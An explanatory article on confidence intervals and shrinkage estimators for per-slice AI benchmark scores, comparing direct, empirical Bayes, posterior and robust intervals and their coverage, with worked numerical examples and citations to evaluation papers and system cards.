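# Shrinkage and constant coverage in confidence intervals for per-slice AI benchmark scores

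## Per-slice scores and what a confidence interval promises

An AI benchmark is a set of test items, such as questions or tasks, used to score a model. Evaluators usually publish the average score over all items and then break it down by topic, language, task type or demographic group. A *slice* is any subset of the items that gets its own score. Many slices contain few items, so their scores depend a good deal on which items happened to be in the test, and a confidence interval is the usual way to show how much.

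Shrinkage can often improve a noisy slice score by pulling it toward a value learned from the other slices. The usual intervals for shrunken scores contain the true score at the stated rate on average over the slices, but the rate can be much lower for an unusual slice. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, describes another kind of interval, going back to a 1963 paper by Pratt, that also uses the other slices but avoids this problem.

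### How evaluators report small slices

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a "council" of language models in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. Three models answer a research question independently, and a fourth sorts their answers into notes and then, in a separate call, writes the final answer from those notes. The benchmark has 100 tasks in ten domains, including 20 in Finance and six each in Law, Medicine, Personalized Assistant and Needle in a Haystack (questions that depend on specific facts). The Council averaged 70.98 overall. Its highest and lowest domain scores, 95.55 in Law and 44.20 in Needle in a Haystack, both came from domains with six tasks.

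Wu and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. They resampled a domain's tasks 10,000 times, recomputed the average difference between the Council and each rival model, and kept the middle 95% of the results. They call these intervals descriptive and do not adjust for how many there are. They did the same for groups of questions sorted by length. On the 55 longest questions, the Council beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.11 points, with an interval from 4.80 to 7.50. On the seven shortest, it lost by 2.30 points, with an interval from −16.83 to 7.67. The second interval is about nine times as wide as the first. The difference in group size accounts for a factor of only 2.8, so the results on the short questions must also have varied more from question to question.

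AI laboratories often provide less than that in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, lists safety scores for eight categories of disallowed content to three decimal places. The table has no intervals or item counts, though the text names the categories where a change was statistically significant.

The models' extremism scores are 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, and the smallest number of conversations that can produce all three is 53 (with 50, 49 and 48 passes). For hate, the smallest number is 57. Multiples of these numbers would also fit, and the calculation assumes one pass/fail verdict per conversation. But if 53 is right, the drop in the extremism score from 0.943 for the previous production model to 0.906 for GPT-5.6 Sol is a difference of two conversations. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable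 in that category, which seems fair.

Practice varies even within a company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, gives 95% confidence intervals in a table of tests against known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For image inputs, the text describes a drop in the hate category as not statistically significant.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 instead pools its results. Anthropic tested harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 112 combinations, but the main table gives a single rate of harmless responses, 94.67% (± 0.73%). The card attributes most of the shortfall against the earlier Claude Opus 5, at 96.34%, to the area of illegal substances. The pooled rate has a small margin of error, but it doesn't show how the model did on a single combination, such as illegal substances in Hindi.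 Some areas have their own tables. In long conversations testing child safety, Claude Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time (± 6%), against 89% (± 5%) for Claude Mythos 5.

The problem gets worse when evaluators cross several attributes. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and six are female, over 80 and Hispanic. The data contain 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity, and nearly half have fewer than 25 patients. The standard approach, according to the paper, is to split the data and analyze each group separately. In practice, evaluators tend to drop groups too small for this or merge them into a catch-all such as "other".

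### True means, standard errors and direct intervals

What a reader normally wants from a slice is its *true mean*, the score the slice would have if evaluators could draw unlimited items from the same source. For the Council's Law domain, that is the average over all the law questions of this kind that might have been in the benchmark. (Someone who cares only about those six particular tasks has no sampling problem, but hardly anyone reads a benchmark that way.)

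The *standard error* is the standard deviation of a score over repeated draws of the same number of items. It measures how far the score typically lands from the true mean because of which items happened to be drawn. If single items have standard deviation s and the slice has n independent items, the standard error is s/√n. The Council's scores on single tasks had a standard deviation of 22.79 over the whole benchmark. A slice with the same standard deviation would have a standard error of 9.3 points with six tasks and 5.1 points with twenty.

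A standard error based on the choice of tasks doesn't include other sources of error, such as differences between graders. When Wu and colleagues had a second model grade 120 of the same answers, the two graders' scores differed by 3.54 points on average.

A *direct interval* is a confidence interval computed from one slice's data alone. When the score is roughly normally distributed and the standard error is known, the 95% direct interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With few items, the standard error is a rough estimate, so the multiplier must be larger: 2.57 for six items.

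The example used from here on is a benchmark with 40 slices, each with 64 pass/fail questions. The *pool mean*, which is the average of the slices' true means, is 80%. The standard error of a slice's score is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the slice's true mean and n is its number of questions. At 80% with 64 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 64) = 0.05, or 5 points. The formula gives 6.1 points for a slice with a true mean of 60% and 2.7 points for one at 95%, but to keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses 5 points for every slice and treats scores as normally distributed. Intervals suited to pass/fail data avoid these simplifications. The slices' true means have a standard deviation of 5 points around the pool mean, which is called the *between-slice spread* and written τ.

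The direct interval in this example is plus or minus 9.8 points. A slice that scores 72% gets an interval from 62.2% to 81.8%, so the model could be seriously weak there or slightly better than average. Halving the width would take four times as many questions, or 10,240 instead of 2,560.

### Why small slices produce most of the extreme scores

Herlihy and colleagues note that the variance of a slice's score is typically inversely proportional to its number of items. Small slices therefore tend to appear at both the top and bottom of a ranking by score, even when the model is equally good on every slice.

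Suppose a different benchmark has 20 slices of 16 questions and 20 slices of 256 questions, and every slice has a true mean of 80%. About one in five of the small slices will score below 70%, and about one in seven will score above 90%. Fewer than one in 5,000 of the large slices will do either. Someone who looked only at the ranking would find about four "weak" topics and about three "strong" ones, all of them small slices, even though every slice has the same true mean.

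In the running example the slices are all the same size, so this affects them equally. Noise still spreads the observed scores more widely than the true means. The variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true means plus the squared standard error, 25 + 25 = 50, so their standard deviation is 7.1 points, compared with 5 for the true means. The lowest of 40 normal draws falls on average about 2.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest score in the table will be near 65%, while the lowest true mean is nearer 69%. The slice with the lowest score often isn't the one with the lowest true mean.

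It is hard to say how much of this applies to the Council's domains. Four of the ten domains have six tasks, so six-task domains would take both the top and bottom places two times in fifteen even if size had no effect. The small samples may well have exaggerated the 51-point gap between Law and Needle in a Haystack, but it is too large to be due to luck alone. Wu and colleagues have a sensible explanation for the low end, which is that the models worked without search and these tasks require specific facts that such models often leave out.

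### Three kinds of coverage

The "95%" attached to an interval is a coverage rate, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true mean. Statisticians define a repetition in at least three ways, and an interval can have 95% coverage under one definition but not under another. Below, θᵢ is the true mean of slice i and Cᵢ is its interval.

*Constant coverage* holds a slice's true mean fixed and redraws only the test questions. The interval must then contain the true mean 95% of the time, and this must hold wherever the true mean lies:

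Pr(θᵢ ∈ Cᵢ | θᵢ) = 0.95 for every possible value of θᵢ.

If a slice in the running example has a true mean of 68% and the model is repeatedly given a fresh set of 64 questions from it, 95% of the resulting direct intervals contain 68%. Coverage is also 95% for a slice with a true mean of 80% or 92%, because a score lands within 9.8 points of the true mean in 95% of draws, whatever the true mean is.

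*Average coverage* holds all 40 true means fixed, redraws the questions in every slice, and requires only that the 40 separate coverage rates average out to 95%:

(1/40) × Σ Pr(θᵢ ∈ Cᵢ | θᵢ) = 0.95, with the sum running over the 40 slices.

A requirement of 95% average coverage does not guarantee coverage for any particular slice. If 38 slices had 100% coverage and two had none, the average would still be 95%.

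*Empirical Bayes coverage* redraws the true means as well. Each repetition starts with new true means from some population of possible slices, here a normal distribution with mean 80% and standard deviation 5 points, and then draws new questions. With g as the density of that population, the requirement is

∫ Pr(θ ∈ C | θ) g(θ) dθ = 0.95.

The name comes from *empirical Bayes* methods, which use a prior distribution for the true means and estimate its parameters from the slices themselves. According to Hoff, people who use these methods imagine, "justifiably or not", that the groups in the data are a random sample from a larger population of groups.

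A deliberately bad interval shows how much the three can differ. It ignores the model's answers and gives every slice the same range, 70.2% to 89.8%, which is the pool mean plus or minus 1.96 times the between-slice spread. Because the spread equals the standard error in this example, the interval is exactly as wide as the direct one. Its empirical Bayes coverage is also exactly 95%, since 95% of the population lies inside it.

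For any particular slice, however, the interval's coverage is either 100% or zero. The interval always contains a true mean of 80% and never contains one of 68%, however many questions the model answers. Average coverage depends on which 40 slices are in the benchmark. It is 95% if two of the true means lie outside the interval and 90% if four do. With 40 draws from this population, four or more will lie outside about one time in seven.

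About two of the 40 direct intervals miss in a typical run of the benchmark, and a fresh set of questions usually changes which ones. But the flat interval misses on the same slices every time, the ones where the model is weakest or strongest.

The standard empirical Bayes interval is a compromise between the flat interval and the direct interval, and it has a milder form of the flat interval's fault. Hoff computes its coverage for a case where the spread equals the standard error, as it does here. Coverage is above 95% for slices whose true mean is near the pool mean, and it drops toward zero as the true mean moves away. Hoff points out that the outlying groups are "likely the groups of highest concern". In an AI evaluation, they would include the language a model handles worst or the policy area where it most often gives harmful answers.

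Each of the three requirements implies any weaker ones. If every slice has 95% coverage whatever its true mean, then average coverage is also 95% over any fixed set of slices and over a population. Inferring a stronger requirement from a weaker one takes extra assumptions. Hoff notes that an empirical Bayes interval should have roughly the right average coverage over a fixed set of groups if the estimated population is close to the actual distribution of their true means. No similar argument establishes the right coverage for a single slice.

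Average coverage may be good enough for a chart of 40 bars that readers will only skim. But someone deciding whether to deploy a model in Yoruba needs a reliable interval for that one slice, and average coverage over the other languages gives little assurance of that.

Treating slices as draws from one population usually rests on *exchangeability*, which means that before anyone sees the scores, there is no reason to expect any particular slice to score higher or vary more than another. Swapping the slices' labels would then not change anyone's expectations. The Council's ten domains arguably fail this condition, because it was predictable that models without search would struggle with Needle in a Haystack. Pooling poorly chosen slices can produce misleading estimates.

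Direct intervals need no such assumption, but they don't use any information from the other slices. Suppose one slice in the running example scores 60%, which gives it a direct interval from 50.2% to 69.8%. The other 39 slices are good evidence that most true means in this benchmark lie between 70% and 90%, which makes the upper part of the interval much more plausible than the lower part. Can an interval for this slice use the other 39 and still contain the slice's true mean 95% of the time, whatever that mean is?

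## Estimating the spread between slices and shrinking the scores

Any interval that uses the other 39 slices needs two numbers from them, the pool mean and the between-slice spread τ. The running example has so far treated both as known, at 80% and 5 points. A real evaluator has to estimate them from only a table of scores and question counts. These estimates also give each slice a *shrunken score*, its own score pulled part of the way toward the pool mean. On average over the slices, shrunken scores are closer to the true means than raw scores are.

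### The calculation

The simplest version is the empirical Bayes method that Herlihy and colleagues derive in an appendix. They assume that the true means are normally distributed around the pool mean, and that each score is normally distributed around its slice's true mean.

The calculation starts with a standard error for each slice. Computing it from the slice's own items is unreliable when there are few of them. For example, if a model passes all 16 questions in a slice, putting the observed score of 100% into √(p(1−p)/n) gives a standard error of zero. The slice's score then isn't shrunk at all, even though 16 questions are weak evidence that the model would pass every question of that kind.

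Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by assuming that item scores have the same variance, σ², in every slice, so that a slice's squared standard error is σ²/n. They estimate σ² within each slice by the bootstrap and average the results, giving larger slices more weight. On their diabetes data, direct intervals built from these pooled standard errors had close to their stated coverage, while intervals built from separate estimates for each slice fell well short. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption and admit that it is strong. It can't be exactly right for pass/fail questions, because their variance depends on the slice's true mean.

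When all slices are the same size, the pool mean is the plain average of their scores. When sizes differ, Herlihy and colleagues start with an average weighted by number of questions, then estimate τ and recompute the average with weights of 1/(τ² + squared standard error). If τ is 5 points, a slice of 256 questions then counts four times as much as a slice of 16, rather than sixteen times as much, because even a perfectly measured slice is only one example of how the true means vary. The pool mean can therefore differ from the benchmark's overall score, in which every question counts equally.

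To estimate τ², the evaluator takes the variance of the observed scores and subtracts the part due to noise, which is the squared standard error. In the running example this is 50 − 25 = 25, which makes τ 5 points. For slices of different sizes, Herlihy and colleagues use

τ̂² = [Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)² − Σ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)sᵢ²] / (1 − Σ aᵢ²),

where yᵢ is the score of slice i, sᵢ is its standard error, aᵢ is its share of all the items, and ȳ is the item-weighted average score. The result can be negative, because the scores sometimes happen to vary less than their standard errors predict. A variance can't be negative, so they replace any negative result with zero.

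The shrinkage weight is the share of the final estimate that comes from the slice's own data:

w = τ² / (τ² + squared standard error), and shrunken score = pool mean + w × (score − pool mean).

With 64 questions per slice, w is 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5. A slice that scores 65% is 15 points below the pool mean, and its shrunken score is half as far below, at 72.5%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger slices with the same pool mean and spread. The typical error is the root mean square distance from the true mean across slices.

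| Questions | Standard error | Shrinkage weight | A score of 65% becomes | Typical error of raw score | Typical error of shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 points | 0.2 | 77% | 10 points | 4.5 points |
| 64 | 5 points | 0.5 | 72.5% | 5 points | 3.5 points |
| 256 | 2.5 points | 0.8 | 68% | 2.5 points | 2.2 points |

Most of the benefit goes to the small slices. With 256 questions, the raw score is already good enough that shrinking hardly matters.

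Shrinking can also change the order of the slices. A 16-question slice that scores 60% ranks below a 256-question slice that scores 72%. After shrinking, the small slice is at 76% and the large one at 73.6%. Shrinking corrects the tendency of small slices to fill both ends of a ranking.

### Why shrinking helps even when the true means are fixed

The calculation treats the true means as draws from a normal distribution. But a model's true mean on Yoruba questions is a fixed number, and an evaluator may see no reason to treat it as random. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), proved that shrinking reduces the total squared error even when the true means are fixed.

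Part of the reason is easy to see. Hold all 40 true means fixed, redraw only the questions, and pull every score toward the pool mean with the same weight w. Ignoring the small error in the pool mean itself, the expected total squared error is

w² × (sum of squared standard errors) + (1 − w)² × (sum of squared distances of the true means from the pool mean).

Without shrinkage, w is 1 and the total is 40 × 25 = 1,000. Pulling every score 1% of the way in, so that w is 0.99, cuts the first term by about 20. The second term grows by one ten-thousandth of the squared distances, which is 0.1 in the running example and would be 10 if the true means were ten times as spread out. A small enough amount of shrinkage therefore helps whatever the true means are.

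The difficulty is that the right amount depends on how spread out the true means are, which nobody knows. James and Stein showed that an evaluator can estimate the amount from the same scores and still come out ahead. In the basic case, each score has a standard error of 1 and the evaluator picks the target in advance. Their rule multiplies each score's distance from the target by

1 − (p − 2)/S,

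where p is the number of slices and S is the sum of the squared distances. The raw scores have an expected total squared error of p. With the James–Stein rule, the total is only 2 when every true mean equals the target. It rises toward p as the true means move away, but never reaches it. The result needs at least three slices. With one or two, no rule beats the raw scores for some true means without doing worse for others.

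When the target is the average of the scores themselves, p − 3 replaces p − 2 and the method needs at least four slices. For the running example, that rule gives a shrinkage weight of 1 − 37 × 25/S, where S is now computed from scores in points. The empirical Bayes weight is 1 − 39 × 25/S, which is nearly the same in practice. Averaged over benchmarks like this one, the James–Stein version has a total squared error of about 538, compared with 1,000 for the raw scores and 500 for someone who knows the pool mean and τ exactly.

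Efron and Morris connected the two ways of thinking in 1973. They assumed normally distributed true means and worked out the average error for every possible spread. The error depends on the true means only through their total squared distance from the target, so these averages determine the error for any fixed set of true means. In their best-known application, they shrank the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 at-bats each, which cut the mean squared error in predicting the rest of the season by more than half.

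The theorem is about the total error, however, and the error on a single slice can rise. With a weight of 0.5, a slice whose true mean is d points from the pool mean has an expected squared error of 6.25 + 0.25d², against 25 for its raw score. Shrinking therefore helps only if d is less than about 8.7 points. (In general, d² must be less than 2τ² plus the squared standard error.) A slice with a true mean of 68% gets a shrunken score that averages 74%, and its typical error rises from 5 points to 6.5. About three of the 40 slices, the weakest and strongest ones, will be far enough from the pool mean that shrinking increases their expected error.

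James and Stein's main result also assumes equal standard errors. Khodak and colleagues discuss a 1975 extension by Bock for slices of different sizes, but it shrinks every slice's score by the same fraction, even though a slice with more data should shrink less. The weights in the table above vary with slice size, but they rely more heavily on the assumption that the true means come from one distribution.

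Shrunken scores also make a model look more even than it is. In the running example, the standard deviation is 7.1 points for the raw scores, 5 for the true means, and 3.5 for the shrunken scores. Khodak and colleagues warn that this bias toward "less disparity" could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. An evaluator describing how uneven a model is should report the estimate of τ, because the raw scores overstate the spread and the shrunken scores understate it.

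### Shrinking toward a prediction

An evaluator often knows something about the slices in advance, such as how much text exists in each language. In *Estimates of Income for Small Places* (1979), Fay and Herriot used this kind of information to estimate income per person in American places with fewer than 1,000 people, where the census sample was too small to be reliable. They fitted a regression and shrank each place's sample figure toward the value predicted for that place, rather than toward one national average. Their estimates had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the county averages.

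The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the regression prediction replaces the pool mean and τ is the spread of the true means around the predictions. Suppose half the slices in the running example are in widely spoken languages, with an average true mean of 84%, and half are in less common ones, with an average of 76%. Language type accounts for 16 of the 25 units of variance between slices. The remaining 9 units give a τ of 3 points, so the shrinkage weight falls to 9/34, or 0.26. The average squared error of the shrunken scores drops from 12.5 to 6.6.

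A less common language that scores 65% now moves to 73.1%, but a widely spoken one with the same score moves to 79.0%. If the model is bad at the widely spoken language, the better predictor has made the problem harder to see. That language's score is 19 points, or 3.3 standard deviations, below its prediction, which is a good reason to look at the slice's questions before shrinking anything. Fay and Herriot guarded against such cases by not letting an estimate move more than one standard error from the sample figure, which would stop this slice at 70%.

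The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues applies the idea to slices defined by several attributes at once. Their 32 groups of diabetes patients combine four categories of race or ethnicity, four age bands and two genders. The regression has an indicator for each of those ten categories, so the estimate for a small group can draw on data from other groups in the same age band, for example. It also has an indicator for each of the 32 groups, so a group's estimate can differ from what its attributes predict. The regression also includes a few clinical averages, such as the number of hospital stays in the previous year.

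They fit the model with the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients. It minimizes

Σ (prediction − score)² / (squared standard error) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients).

When λ is zero, the group indicators account for all the differences between groups and the method returns the raw scores, while a very large λ gives every group the same value. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If a group's own indicator is among them, the group's estimate depends only on the attributes it shares with other groups.

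In 2024, Herlihy and colleagues ran tests with a simple model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the model's performance on 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and a James–Stein rule were all much more accurate than analyzing each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best on the small groups, and empirical Bayes did marginally better on the large ones. Structured regression therefore added little accuracy over the simpler calculations, and Herlihy and colleagues prefer it mainly because it can use extra information and comes with established methods for intervals and tests.

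*SureMap* builds the same kind of sharing into the prior distribution. For groups defined by sex and age, it treats a group's true mean as the sum of a shared level, an effect of sex, an effect of age, and a remainder specific to that group. Each part has its own spread, so there are four spreads for two attributes and eight for three. If the estimated spread for age is large, the estimates for groups of the same age shrink strongly toward one another. If only the group-specific spread is large, the groups share little information and their estimates stay close to the raw scores.

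Khodak and colleagues choose these spreads with Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), a formula that estimates how large an estimator's error is without knowing the true means. For simple shrinkage in the running example, the estimated average squared error at weight w is

(1 − w)² × 50 + 2w × 25 − 25,

where 50 is the variance of the observed scores and 25 is the squared standard error. This is 25 for the raw scores (w = 1), 25 again if every slice gets the pool mean (w = 0), and 12.5 at the minimum, where w is 0.5. Minimizing SURE therefore leads to the same weight as before. *SureMap* does the same thing with several spreads at once.

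The 2024 experiments with *SureMap* included a language model, Llama 3 70B, that predicted people's income from census records, and a small speech recognizer, Whisper-tiny, tested on speakers from nine age and three sex categories. On the income and diabetes data, *SureMap* was significantly more accurate than the raw scores, Bock's rule and structured regression, especially for groups with little data. On the speech data, it did about as well as Bock's rule, but giving every group the overall average worked best when data were extremely scarce. Most of *SureMap*'s benefit came from the shared level and the single-attribute effects. In the single-dataset version, adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse.

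The largest gains that Khodak and colleagues report come from a version that also borrows information across datasets. They trained an income model on California's census data and evaluated it in 49 other states and Puerto Rico, by race, sex and age. With a tenth of the data, the typical error was half that of the raw scores, and results improved in 48 of the 50 places. In a similar test on 20 sets of speech recordings, the error was 2 to 3.5 times smaller in every set. These figures show what an evaluator can gain from having the same groups' scores from elsewhere, such as an earlier benchmark, rather than from shrinking a single table.

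Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they estimate a drug's effect in 10 to 30 subgroups of patients. They can fit one shrinkage model for age groups and another for sex, or a single model for all the subgroups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reported that no simulation study had compared the two approaches, and set out to provide one.

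### When the spread itself is uncertain

The simple calculation treats its estimate of τ as exact, but with 40 slices of 64 questions the estimate is very imprecise. The variance of the observed scores has an expected value of 50, but falls anywhere between about 30 and 75 in 95% of runs. The estimate of τ then ranges from 2.3 to 7.0 points, and the shrinkage weight from 0.18 to 0.66. For the slice that scored 65%, the shrunken score could be anywhere from 70.0% to 77.4%, depending on how the other slices happened to score.

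With only ten slices, the estimate of τ² is zero about one time in eight, even though the real spread is 5 points. Every slice then gets the pool mean, whatever its own score, and the formula implies no remaining uncertainty in any of them.

A full hierarchical Bayesian model deals with this by giving τ a prior distribution. It averages the shrunken scores over all possible values of τ, weighting each value by its prior probability and its fit to the scores. Suppose the ten scores have a variance of exactly 25, so that the estimate of τ is zero, and one of the slices scored 72%. The simple calculation moves that slice to the pool mean of 80%. But a spread of 5 points fits these scores 42% as well as a spread of zero, so it can't be ruled out. If the full model treats every value of τ as equally plausible beforehand, the average shrinkage weight is about 0.25 and the slice moves to 78%.

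In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published software for fitting such models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The software works directly with counts of right and wrong answers, so the scores don't need to be roughly normal. Each domain has its own success probability p, and the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), follow a normal distribution across domains. The mean and spread of that distribution have priors, and the software estimates all these quantities together by random sampling. Users have to check that the sampling has converged, for instance by running four separate chains and seeing whether they agree.

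One of their examples tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model estimates success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and puts overall performance midway between them. The plain average over all 8,025 questions is about 78%, because there are more than five times as many reasoning questions. The example usefully illustrates the difference between a pool mean and an overall score, but it is a weak test of shrinkage because both domains are so large that the estimates hardly move, and two domains give very little information about the spread between domains.

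The example also shows how much can depend on the prior for τ. It uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 1.6 points near a success rate of 80%. Coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8 in log-odds, but with thousands of questions the data easily override the prior. Small slices have too little data to do that. For the ten slices above, a rough calculation with this prior gives an average shrinkage weight of 0.07 and moves the slice that scored 72% to 79.4%.

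Luettgau and colleagues call their priors "mildly informative". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, criticize *HiBayES* for using "non-informative" ones. Neither description fits this prior when slices are small, because it nearly assumes that the slices are all alike. Users can set a different prior, and Luettgau and colleagues advise them to check their choice by simulating results from it before looking at any data. Someone who expects slices to differ by 5 points or more would notice that slices simulated from the default prior hardly differ.

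Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of answers. For the slice that scored 72%, the two priors tried here give 78.0% and 79.4%. An evaluator could publish both figures to show readers that the choice of prior changes the estimate by about 1.4 points. With 40 slices instead of ten, the scores constrain τ more tightly, so the prior matters less.

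Evidence that full Bayesian models do better in AI evaluation is still limited. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, compares them with ordinary confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. This stability is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a model with a very tight prior would give stable estimates even if they were wrong.

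Another approach is to collect more data where the uncertainty is greatest. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the same institute that keeps testing a model on a task until the interval for its success rate is narrow enough. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, it would have cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97% and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program analyzes each combination of model and task separately, so it doesn't shrink slice scores toward one another, but an evaluator could use the saved runs to test the slices that are still uncertain. For a small slice, those runs should go to new questions, since asking the same 16 questions again doesn't show how the model would do on others.

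## Building intervals that cover on average across slices

A shrunken score needs its own interval because shrinking reduces the noise but adds a bias toward the pool mean. The standard interval accounts for both effects and has the right average coverage across slices if their true means follow a normal distribution. A more conservative version maintains average coverage without that assumption. Either interval can still have too little coverage for an individual slice.

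### The posterior interval

The *posterior interval* goes back to papers by Cox in 1975 and Morris in 1983. It treats the normal distribution of true means as a prior and updates it with the slice's score. With normal distributions, the update simply adds the reciprocals of the two variances:

posterior variance = 1 / (1/τ² + 1/SE²) = w × SE²,

where SE is the standard error of the slice's score and w is its shrinkage weight. The 95% interval is

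shrunken score ± 1.96 × √w × SE.

In the running example, the posterior variance is 12.5, which gives a standard deviation of 3.5 points and an interval of plus or minus 6.9 points. The direct interval is plus or minus 9.8 points.

Adding up the errors in the shrunken score gives the same variance. Noise contributes w² × SE², which is 6.25, and the pull toward the pool mean contributes (1 − w)² × τ², which is also 6.25. But the pull's contribution is an average over slices. The pull adds far more error to an unusual slice than to one near the pool mean, yet the posterior interval has the same width for both.

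A slice that scores 65% has a shrunken score of 72.5%, and its posterior interval runs from 65.6% to 79.4%, which excludes both the observed score and the pool mean of 80%. This follows from the assumption that the true means are normal with a spread of 5 points. If they are, 95% of the slices that score 65% have true means inside that interval, because most of them were partly unlucky in their questions. Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, calls this conditional coverage. It is calculated with the score held fixed, rather than the true mean as in constant coverage.

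In this example, the posterior interval excludes a slice's raw score when that score is more than 13.9 points from the pool mean, which happens for about two slices in 40. These slices will puzzle readers if a table shows only raw scores beside the intervals, so it should also show the shrunken scores.

The formula also treats w as known, although the evaluator has estimated it from the same 40 scores. Morris suggested widening the interval to allow for this. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2021), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, give the correction for a known pool mean. It adds

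2 × (1 − w)² × (score − pool mean)² / (number of slices − 2)

to the posterior variance. For the slice that scored 65%, this adds 3.0 to the original 12.5 and widens the interval to plus or minus 7.7 points. It adds nothing for a slice that scored exactly 80%, since that score stays put whatever the weight is. Laird and Louis proposed a bootstrap for the same purpose in 1987. According to Hoff, applied work typically ignores the problem.

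### How coverage falls with distance from the pool mean

Suppose a slice's true mean is d points below the pool mean, and the model repeatedly gets fresh questions from that slice. The shrunken score then averages (1 − w) × d points too high. Its own standard error is w × SE, which is smaller than that of the raw score. Dividing the first by the second gives the bias in standard errors of the shrunken score:

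b = (1 − w) × d / (w × SE) = SE × d / τ².

The posterior interval extends 1.96/√w of these standard errors to each side, so its coverage is

Φ(1.96/√w − b) − Φ(−1.96/√w − b),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A slice above the pool mean has the same coverage as one equally far below it.

In the running example, the shrunken score has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the interval extends 2.77 standard errors to each side. If a slice's true mean is 65%, its shrunken score averages 72.5%, which is three standard errors too high, so the interval usually doesn't reach down to 65%.

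| True mean | Distance from pool mean, in standard errors of the raw score | Average shrunken score | Coverage of the posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 80% | 99% |
| 75% | 1 | 77.5% | 96% |
| 70% | 2 | 75% | 78% |
| 65% | 3 | 72.5% | 41% |
| 60% | 4 | 70% | 11% |

Coverage falls to 95% at a distance of 5.6 points from the pool mean. About a quarter of a normal population, or roughly ten of the 40 slices, lies further out. Most of these slices have coverage only a little below 95%, and the extra coverage near the pool mean makes up for the shortfall.

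When the interval for a weak slice misses the true mean, it almost always lies too high. For the slice with a true mean of 65%, the interval misses 59% of the time, and each time an evaluator who trusts it will overestimate the model's performance on that slice.

Coverage is lowest for slices with few questions, because their estimates shrink the most. For a slice with a true mean of 68%, coverage is 84% with 256 questions, 64% with 64 questions, and 34% with 16 questions.

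We can't tell from the data which row of the table applies to a slice, because that depends on the slice's unknown true mean. A low score is a warning sign, but some slices that score 65% have true means of 75%, and their intervals are fine.

### An interval for the worst case

The posterior interval has 95% coverage on average if the true means are normally distributed. With another distribution, more slices may lie where coverage is poor. Evaluators have no particular reason to expect normality. For example, a model might be about equally good at most topics and very bad at a few.

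Armstrong and colleagues work out how low average coverage can fall when only the spread of the slices is known. In the running example, the worst case keeps the spread at 5 points but puts about 89% of the slices exactly at the pool mean and 11% of them 15 points away, split evenly above and below. Coverage is 99.4% for the slices at the mean and 41% for the others, so the average is about 93%. That is a mild failure on average, but four or five slices in 40 account for most of the misses.

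When the shrinkage weight is smaller, the average can fall further. The lower limit for any weight is

1 − 1/max(z², 1),

where z is the normal multiplier. For a nominal 95% interval, z is 1.96 and the limit is 74%. For a nominal 90% interval, it is 63%.

The 74% follows from Chebyshev's inequality. As the weight on the slice's own score approaches zero, the posterior interval approaches the pool mean plus or minus 1.96 times the spread, the same flat interval that does not depend on the model's answers. Up to 1/1.96², or 26%, of a distribution can lie 1.96 or more standard deviations from its mean, which leaves as little as 74% inside the interval, compared with 95% for a normal distribution.

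As a rule of thumb, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that average coverage will be within 5 percentage points of the stated level if the weight is at least 0.3. With a spread of 5 points and a pool mean of 80%, a slice needs at least 28 questions to reach that weight, and many published slices have fewer.

Their *robust interval* keeps the shrunken score at its center and replaces the multiplier. For a multiplier χ, the interval is the shrunken score plus or minus χ × w × SE. A slice with bias b then has a miss rate of

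Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b).

The average of b² over the slices must equal SE²/τ², which is 1 in the running example. A computer searches all distributions of b that satisfy this condition for the one with the highest average miss rate, then raises χ until that rate is 5%. In the example, χ is 3.26, compared with 2.77 for the posterior interval, and the robust interval is plus or minus 8.1 points. For the slice that scored 65%, it runs from 64.4% to 80.6%.

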